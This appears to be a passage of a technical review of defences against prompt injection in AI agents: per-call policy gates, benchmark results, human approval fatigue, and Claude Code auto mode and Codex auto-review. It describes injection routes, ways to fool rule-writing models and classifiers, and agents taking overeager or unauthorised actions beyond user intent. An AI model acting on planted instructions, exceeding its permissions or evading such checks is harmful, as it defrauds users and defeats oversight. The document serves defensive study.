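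Adding reviewers may not help much. The Australian guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. If every agent reads the same forged letter about Harlow's new bank, they may all make the same mistake.

It is safer to let the model refuse calls that the rules allow, but not approve calls that the rules refuse. An attacker who fools the model then still can't make any call that the rules refuse. But the model can no longer approve the credit note or the euro invoice, so the company loses much of the flexibility that made a model attractive.

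### A person as the judge

A company can send the hardest cases to people. The Australian guidance says system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided, the grey text could lead it to conclude that Harlow's payment needs no approval.

NIST warns about consent fatigue, which attackers already exploit by sending people repeated login prompts until they approve one without thinking. A clerk who has to approve an agent's every lookup and payment may learn to click "allow" the same way. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce prompts. For example, the clerk could review the whole batch of payments once.

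The approval screen also has to describe the real action. Brauchler gives the example of a person who agrees to a friend request while the system transfers money. The screen should take its details from the call, not from the agent's summary. Even an accurate summary can leave out the important fact. The clerk would probably approve "Pay Harlow Timber $8,200", but might stop if the screen showed the new account number beside the one in the register.

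A simpler option is to let the agent prepare work without completing it. Clinton recommends that an agent that reads untrusted sources should only draft emails, and that a person should review them before they are sent. The invoice agent could prepare the payments and let the clerk release them. This still saves much of the time, but it relies on the clerk to notice a wrong account number.

### Official guidance and Anthropic's framework

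The Australian guidance, published in May 2026, comes from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends checking identity and authorisation for each request through a central policy decision point. It also recommends prompt injection filters as one of several layers, so it does not treat per-action checks as a replacement for classifiers.

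Its advice on provenance is weaker. It says agents should consider how far to trust their data sources when making decisions, which leaves the judgement to the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead. It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers hardly fits that description, so a company that followed the advice closely might let the agent prepare invoices but not pay them. The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

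NIST's project is at an earlier stage. Its draft was open for comment from February to April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", where the draft used "AI". The page now has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and NIST still accepts feedback. NIST plans a practice guide with example systems but has not yet published it.

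The draft proposes using the provenance of prompts and data to inform policy decisions about an agent's actions, which would cover the emailed account number. But the draft's initial scope includes only agents within an enterprise, not outside agents from untrusted sources. If Harlow used its own agent to send invoices, the furniture maker would need other guidance on dealing with it.

Anthropic published its three-tier framework in May 2026. According to Pomerium's summary, the lowest tier grants access by role and refuses everything else, the middle tier also considers context such as the time and the sensitivity of the data, and only the top tier re-evaluates authorisation at every action. Anthropic calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so "Advanced" could mean either the middle or the top tier.

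Pomerium says that most organisations should aim for the middle tier, and that the top tier suits regulated industries, national security and other cases where a breach would have severe consequences. The Australian guidance, by contrast, recommends a decision on each request and does not limit that advice to high-risk organisations. Pomerium also reports that Anthropic expects today's top tier to become standard as the field develops.

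Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* praises the framework's controls but objects that someone still has to decide what authority each agent has for a given action, task and set of data. In the Harlow payment, for example, a top-tier system could recheck the agent's role and context at every call and still pay the attacker if it ignored the source of the account number. Pomerium's summary lists provenance under observability, which covers what a company records, rather than under access, so the system might record in detail where the false number came from without using that information to block the payment.

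## Experiments on checking each action

Since 2025, researchers have built systems that check every tool call in roughly the way the invoice example requires, and tested them on simulated office work. On the most widely used benchmark, the best systems now stop every attack their developers tried. They also block some of the user's own work, and how much they block varies greatly between systems and even between tests of the same system.

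### AgentDojo

Most of these studies use AgentDojo, which has four settings: office work, travel, banking and messaging. Liu also used these settings to test injection detectors. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a text file and inviting a colleague to Slack, a messaging service, using the email address on her website. Tasks can take up to 18 tool calls.

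The benchmark also has 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker plants instructions where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as in an email or a web page. The benchmark runs each user task against every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals make 144 cases. The first version has 629 cases in total.

Researchers report two main scores. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The other is the share of user tasks the agent completes, measured with and without an attack. Ordinary code calculates both scores by inspecting the simulated accounts and mailboxes afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

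The standard attack is a message that addresses the model by name and says the attacker's task must come before the user's. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 47.7% of the time when the attacker also knew the user's name.

Debenedetti and colleagues then tried a simple defence. Before reading any outside text, the agent chose the tools that the user's task required, and it lost access to the rest. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The defence worked in many cases because the user only wanted the agent to read something, while the attacker needed it to send something.

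That result also exposes a weakness in the benchmark. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, sorted AgentDojo's 629 cases and found 524 in which the attacker needs a tool that the user's task does not. Only 85 are like the Harlow Timber fraud, where the attacker uses the same tools with a different value, such as another recipient. A system can therefore score very well on AgentDojo and still be poor at detecting a false account number.

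### CaMeL

Debenedetti and Tramèr, two of AgentDojo's creators, developed CaMeL with other colleagues in 2025. It uses two models, as Brauchler recommends, and adds labels to the data that passes between them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes how it works. For the task of inviting Dora to Slack at the address on her website, the steps would be:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts an email address and sends an invitation.
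2. An interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the invitation goes out, a written policy examines the tool, the address and the label, and allows or refuses the call.

Text planted on Dora's page cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives the page. The text could still supply a false address. The labels are meant to catch such substitutions, but they may not help in this task. The user named the website as the source, so a sensible policy would accept whatever address is on it.

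Fixing the plan in advance also makes some requests very hard to carry out. If the user says "do what Alice's email asks", the planning model can't write the steps beforehand because they depend on the email's contents.

### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) use a request of that kind as the main example in *Progent*. Their system lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call against written rules.

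A model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. They allow only a search for Alice's email, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The email is a to-do list that includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message. Once the agent has the Slack name, the model restricts the posting rule to that name.

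One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The model that updates the rules also reads the planted text, so an attacker might persuade it to add a rule for sending email. Progent limits this danger with a logical test. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

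*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must not allow anything that the old one refused. The check uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Any update that fails the check needs approval. In the AgentDojo experiments, only 6% of updates needed approval.

This leaves the hardest judgement to whoever gives the approval. Alice's to-do list and the stranger's instruction both arrive by email, and both require new permissions. The solver can establish that the permissions are new, but not whether they should be granted in either case.

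With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful. To imitate a careless user, they automatically approved every request for wider permissions in this test, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the 1.0% result. Most of the improvement came from the sensible rules the model wrote at the start, which cut attack success to 2.5% without any updates. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

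Shi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Progent worked. One attacker planted text telling the rule-writing model to allow every tool. The attack success rate stayed between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

### Tests of CaMeL and Progent by other teams

Studies disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks agents complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Li, Cao and Xiao found that CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed with the model Qwen3-max from 66.3% to 43.1%. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured a larger loss across four models, with agents completing 65–88% of tasks without a defence and 18–31% with CaMeL.

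CaMeL kept over 60% of the completed work in one team's tests and between 21% and 47% in the other's. Both teams had to adapt CaMeL to their own software, and both were promoting a rival system. Their results differ enough that neither figure is reliable on its own. Both teams report that CaMeL stops almost every AgentDojo attack.

A newer benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), is harder for both systems. It has tasks in which the agent must follow some outside instructions, such as a website's directions for completing a registration, while ignoring planted ones. *AgentDyn* reports that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggle on this one. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives a likely reason: only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 user tasks fully specify what the agent should do. The rest leave the agent to find out an action or a value.

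Agents with CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and *AutoDojo* reports that AgentDyn's creators got the same result with every model they tried. But CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tools, and the effort of writing them may partly explain the score of zero. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests for this reason, and *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of another benchmark for a similar reason. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents with Progent completed 3–22% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 47–77% for agents without a defence.

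Coding agents pose a different problem because they often write shell commands, which are free text and can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the CaMeL approach to such an agent and tested five models on 200 attack cases for each defence. Neither adaptation measurably improved security. *INFUSE* claims this only for its own adaptations, but the result suggests these methods depend heavily on tools with clearly separated arguments, such as a recipient and an amount.

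### ToolFence

ToolFence, from November 2026, tries to keep CaMeL's security without fixing the whole plan in advance. A model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, then produces capability tokens. Each token covers one kind of call and specifies the source of every sensitive value. If the user asks the agent to pay BillPay $100, the token allows one payment of $100 to BillPay.

A value can also come from a tool result. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the token can require the account number to come from that file. Fixed code compares each proposed call with the tokens. Text from a web page or an email may supply a value that a token calls for, but it can never create a token.

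When a legitimate step has no token, ToolFence uses a separate model to decide whether to approve the missing permission. The model receives the user's request and a description of the permission, such as "a payment whose recipient comes from the request", but not the proposed account number. If it approves, the fixed code still checks the actual values. ToolFence can reuse the approval for later calls of the same kind.

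Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four agent models: GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-max, Gemma-3-27B and Llama3.3-70B. On AgentDojo, attack success rates ranged from 15.5% to 26.4% without ToolFence and fell to zero with it for all four models. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only about two percentage points.

They also ran PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove suspected instructions from outside text before the agent reads it. Their test is the most direct experimental comparison of filtering with checking actions. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-max.

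| Benchmark and source of the attack | No defence | PromptArmor | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text in tool results | 21.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| ASB: text in tool results and in the agent's stored memory | 40.2% | 24.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox: descriptions of the tools themselves | 38.1% | 22.4% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB: instructions spread over many records in a long task | 76.3% | 60.3% | 29.4% |

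On AgentDojo, the field's standard benchmark, the filter did almost as well as ToolFence, completed nearly as many ordinary tasks (63.2% against 64.3%) and was slightly faster. A company that considered only this benchmark would have little reason to prefer checks on actions. Those checks do better than the filter when the attacker delivers instructions by another route or splits them into parts that each look harmless.

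When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's checks on individual values, attack success with Llama3.3-70B on ASB rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. This supports the claim that permission to use a tool is too coarse a control.

Replacing ToolFence with a model that judged every call gave an attack success rate of 7.0%. On ASB's 800 cases, that is about 56 successful attacks, compared with 41 for ToolFence, a difference that could be partly due to chance. The difference in speed was clearer. Tasks took 3.6 times as long as with no defence when a model judged every call, compared with 1.8 times for ToolFence.

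On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, the average time was 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. CaMeL is slow mainly because it writes a program for each task and may have to rewrite it after an error. Li and colleagues also report that ToolFence barely changes token use, but they counted only the agent's tokens, not those used by the models that create tokens and review permissions.

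### ActGov

ActGov puts more of the work into preparing the rules. Before each tool call, software collects facts about the call. Many are simple, such as whether it would delete something. A language model supplies the rest by choosing from fixed lists, such as whether a payee came from the user, a trusted document or planted text. A deterministic interpreter then applies the rules to these facts.

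This gives an attacker less influence than asking a model whether the call is safe, because planted text can at most change an answer on the list. Changing an answer may still be enough for an attack to succeed. If the model records a planted account number as coming from a trusted document, the interpreter will apply its rule to false information, even if the rule itself is sound.

For the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, using examples of ordinary tasks and attacks, and people reviewed its work. A solver searched each draft for any combination of facts that would break a stated security requirement. Zhang and colleagues then froze the rules and tested them on attack cases they had held back.

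Their agents ran on Qwen3.6-flash, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-4o mini. With all four models, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, the drop ranged from zero with Qwen3.6-flash to 17 points with DeepSeek-v4-pro. CaMeL and Progent caused much larger drops on AgentDyn.

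The AgentDyn result may overstate how well the rules work on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the benchmark by pairs of user task and attack, so the same user task could appear in both halves. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 60 tasks, which is every user task in AgentDyn, so GPT-5.5 had probably worked with some of the test tasks while drafting the rules.

The rules worked much less well when applied to unfamiliar tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, agents completed 60% of AgentDyn tasks under rules developed for AgentDyn, but only 10% under rules developed for AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded under the transferred rules because they blocked so many actions. A company that adds a new set of tools may therefore need another round of examples, drafting and review.

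The number of tasks an agent can complete also depends on which model writes the rules. When no human reviewed the rules, those written by DeepSeek-v4-pro let the agent complete 53% of AgentDyn tasks, while those written by two other models let it complete only about 30%. All three sets blocked nearly every attack, so a company that looked only at attack success would not notice that it had chosen one of the worse sets.

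ActGov does not need to run the solver during a task, which should save time, but Zhang and colleagues give no figures for delay or cost.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks every tool call before it runs. When the agent proposes a call, it must declare a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A policy engine checks the purpose, the steps already completed, the source of sensitive values and whether the new permission would be dangerous combined with one the agent already holds. If the call passes, the engine issues a short-lived signed token, which a second component verifies before the tool runs. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

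In AgentCap, an agent can delegate a token to another agent. The new token must be for the same action and resource as the original. It can't have more uses or a later expiry, and it must allow fewer further delegations. In tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

AgentCap would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic's incident-response agent, which asked a second agent in a chat to write a code fix. The first agent sent a message, not a token, and the second already had permission to change code. AgentCap's gate would have checked the second agent against that agent's own permissions.

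AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused or abnormal call. Three such calls in a row bring the score to 0.8 × 0.7³ = 0.274, below the limit of 0.3, and AgentCap then revokes all the agent's permissions. This is a sensible response to the persistent agents in the incident reports, but an outsider could easily use it to stop an agent's work by planting instructions that provoke three refusals.

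Suresh and Gao tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on a later version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. Attack success fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4.

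The researchers wrote the policies by hand and finalized them before the tests. For InjecAgent, however, they used the benchmark's own record of which tool each user task legitimately requires. A company would have no such record for its employees' requests. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Some of the remaining attacks with GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a gate on tools does not check. The others succeeded because the policy did not protect a particular value or did not label a field that an outsider could write in.

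The gate took less than 0.2 milliseconds for every measured check. That figure doesn't include any extra time the agent spends looking for another approach after a refusal, or the work of writing the policies.

### The price in unfinished work

The table compares results on AgentDojo. The teams used different models and test conditions, so the attack and ordinary-task columns are more useful for comparing each system with its own baseline than for ranking the systems.

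| System and who tested it | Attack success, without and with the system | Change in ordinary tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, by its authors | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Not compared here |
| Progent, by Suresh and Gao (GPT-4o) | 45.6% → higher than AgentCap's 5.1% | About −13 points | Not reported |
| CaMeL, by Li and colleagues (Qwen3-max) | 21.2% → 0% | −23 points | 12.95 times the baseline |
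| ToolFence, by its authors | 15.5–26.4% → 0% | About −2 points | 1.63 times the baseline |
| ActGov, by its authors | 3.1–6.9% → 0% | −4 to −14 points | Not reported |
| AgentCap, by its authors | 45.6% → 5.1% and 33.2% → 0% | −3 and −7 points | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |

Each of the 2026 systems did best overall in its own authors' tests, and no outside team appears to have published a test of any of them. The history of CaMeL and Progent suggests that outside results will be less favourable. Progent reduced useful work only slightly in its authors' tests, but by about 13 points in Suresh and Gao's. They attribute much of the loss to model-written rules that allowed only listed values and left out some that the tasks needed.

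Whether ActGov's protection justifies the unfinished tasks depends on how often attacks would succeed without it. Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 tasks, and one in 1,000 involves a planted instruction. With MiniMax-M2.5, 3.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defence, so about three of the 100 attacks would succeed. ActGov would stop those three, but the agents would complete about 12,200 fewer tasks, or roughly 3,900 for each attack stopped.

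The same calculation for AgentCap with GPT-4o gives about 41 attacks stopped and 3,100 tasks lost, or 76 tasks lost for each attack stopped. As models become better at ignoring planted instructions, a check that refuses a fixed share of legitimate work becomes harder to justify for low-stakes tasks. It may still be worthwhile for payments, where one successful attack can cost more than thousands of delayed invoices. The calculation uses the success rates of standard attacks, and a determined attacker might succeed much more often against the unprotected model.

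### Assumptions that the incidents would break

All these systems assume that harmful actions pass through the check. Zhang and colleagues state this explicitly for ActGov, and Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot get around AgentCap's gate. One version of Progent, which runs as a separate proxy, does not cover tools built into the agent. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face would have broken the assumption that harmful actions pass through the check, because they exploited flaws in a package service they had permission to use. A gate might have recorded an ordinary request to that service while the harmful actions happened beyond the gate. It would also need containment to limit what the tools themselves can reach.

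The systems also rely on the user's request being trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee unknowingly gave the agent an attacker's instructions. ToolFence would have treated any address in those instructions as the employee's choice. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a smaller experiment, where ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

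Rules that apply whatever the user asks are a better defence against this. One of ActGov's rules for AgentDyn bans submitting credentials to an untrusted web address. A similar rule would probably have stopped the agent in the phishing exercise, if it covered the command the agent used.

An accurate description of each tool is just as important. ToolFence keeps its reviewed descriptions separate from the ones the agent reads, so a malicious supplier cannot gain permissions by writing instructions into a tool's description. This separation does not protect against an honest mistake by the reviewer, such as when Anthropic approved its own service as an address Claude Cowork could contact. A gate with the same incomplete description would also have allowed the upload to an attacker's account, unless it checked whose account would receive the file.

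Finally, a person or a model has to write a suitable policy. CaMeL and AgentCap rely on people to do this in advance. ActGov uses a model and human reviewers, while Progent and ToolFence have a model write most of the rules for each request. This can be difficult when the request is vague, as it was in the case of the false police tip. The instruction there was to invent example tasks on random web pages, and a model deriving permissions from it could reasonably have allowed the agent to fill in forms or forbidden nearly everything.

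EchoLeak breaks fewer of these assumptions, because the user was honest and the attacker's text arrived in an email. But a gate would have helped only if it treated the outgoing web connection as an action to check.

### Conditions nobody has tested properly

The benchmark attacks come from outsiders, but in several of the worst incidents the model took harmful actions that no outsider had requested. A gate that compares each call with the user's request should be able to stop some of these actions, because the comparison doesn't depend on why the agent made the call. None of these experiments measures how many it would stop.

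Long tasks remain a serious weakness. On AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over search results, emails and calendar entries, between 20% and 38% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence. Each record makes the harmful step look a little more necessary to the job, so the reviewing model may approve a permission that is too broad. The measured success rates may be too low, because Li and colleagues replayed attacks optimised against a different model and gave attackers no chance to adapt to ToolFence.

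Of the papers on these systems, only the Progent paper reports attacks designed specifically to defeat its system. Li and colleagues used six standard kinds of planted message on AgentDojo, and Suresh and Gao ran the same attacks with AgentCap as without it. Neither of these two tests measures how well the system would withstand attackers who adapt to it, and many earlier defences failed against such attackers.

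All the environments are simulations with tidy tools and known correct answers. Real companies have duplicate supplier records, half-finished projects and employees who give their agents unclear instructions. These conditions would probably increase both missed attacks and wrongful refusals, but nobody can use AgentDojo to estimate by how much.

The least tested danger is harm from a series of permitted steps. Shi and colleagues excluded attacks that steer an agent towards one legitimate option over another, and removed two AgentDojo attacks that do this with hotels. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could falsify them and deceive a person too. That is true, but a company whose agent was steered this way would still have booked the wrong hotel.

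Some systems do take earlier steps into account. AgentCap can stop an agent from holding two permissions at once, such as access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside. *AgentTrust*, the interception tool by Chenglin Yang, looks for seven dangerous sequences. In one, an agent reads a file of passwords, encodes it and sends it to a website. Yang reports correct verdicts on 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, but only after patching the rules, so the figure does not show how well the tool handles new attacks. The seven sequences cover familiar forms of hacking, such as stealing data and installing a back door, and none would catch an agent that splits a large purchase into small invoices.

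## What deployed products show about checking and confining agents

The systems tested on AgentDojo worked on simulated mailboxes and bank accounts. Coding agents in daily use already have simpler versions of the same controls. A person or a model approves each action, or a sandbox limits what the agent can reach. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measured their own products.

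### People who click "allow"

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic needed requests it knew were dangerous.

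One company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

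The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be with an employer's database. The low stakes don't explain the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start. But people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so fatigue may not explain all of the decline.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which is reasonable when they can undo the damage but helps little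 when they can't, such as after the agent has sent a password file to a stranger.

Independent studies have also found users approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, reports that among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers of safety-critical systems reported doing this more than others for six of the seven types of action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

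These findings matter for any design that refers its hardest cases to a person. Progent asks for approval when an agent needs wider permissions, and the Australian guidance requires a person's approval for high-stakes actions. If the people approving are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they will let through about six in seven dangerous requests.

Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, which gives some support to the "flight plans" that NIST mentions. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, because they may reject plans for being inefficient.

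An agent's software also has to ask for the user's approval before it does anything risky. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained an attacker's command. Claude Code ran the command while starting up, then asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the user has answered.

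### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most of these questions with a model's decisions. By November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
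2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can usually inspect and reverse those edits.
3. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and work handed to another agent.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reasons through the case and makes the final decision. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about matters such as deleting data or disabling logs, then checks what the user authorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them from a shared server.

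The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

This protection also limits what the classifier can check. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a database or made it up. Auto mode discards much of the provenance information that would have exposed the false account number on the Harlow Timber invoice.

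When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

### How much auto mode misses

Anthropic's best-known figures for auto mode come from its own employees' work. On 10,000 real tool calls, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With such a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

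The quick first decision would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the agent could work with few interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

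Auto mode did much better than people on the commands from the paid testers' sessions, blocking 937 of 1,053. Adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers refused just six commands that auto mode allowed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users choose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because those sessions involve more dangerous work.

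Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation working with Anthropic, found more weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement is more credible because part of the test used attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test and got a much worse result. They wrote 128 server maintenance requests that made the user's aim clear, but not the exact target or how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.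 They chose unusually ambiguous requests and tested an early version, so the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks in coding records, after improvements | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the testers' sessions | Anthropic | 11% |
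| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous maintenance requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

The classifier does best when an action is obviously dangerous and worst when it has to infer what the user meant, so a company can't choose one of these rates without knowing how clear its employees' requests will be.

Auto mode's results against prompt injection look perfect, but they are weak evidence of how well its classifier works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without extra safeguards, though, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83%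 with auto-review, so adding a reviewing model cut successful attacks by roughly two-thirds. OpenAI has since changed auto-review.

### Commands whose text reveals too little

Reading a command correctly may not be enough to judge whether it is safe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on another file in the project, so the same command that removes temporary files in one folder can remove the source code and its entire history in another.

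Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment, disconnects the network and runs the command. A model then judges a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Caper was tested on tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed a file. Claude Code with auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of these tasks. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, with the same agent and the same judging model, the rate fell to 6.9%. The tests did not use Anthropic's models, so the 62.7% does not measure the product as sold, but the comparison isolates the value of observing what a command does.

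The report also reduced false alarms. For each dangerous task, the researchers made a twin with the same command and a harmless tool. In the main version of Caper, the judging model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had only the text and 1.0% when it had the report. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

Caper can only undo changes within its sandbox, and nobody can recall an email or a payment once it is sent, so Caper would have had to judge the Harlow payment before the money left, as the other systems do. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, for example with a tool that does nothing harmful until the trial run ends.

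### Review at the edge of a sandbox

Codex normally runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit an approved folder and run local commands. It must request approval before doing anything beyond those limits. Auto-review sends that request to a second model instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people had to answer three questions instead of 720.

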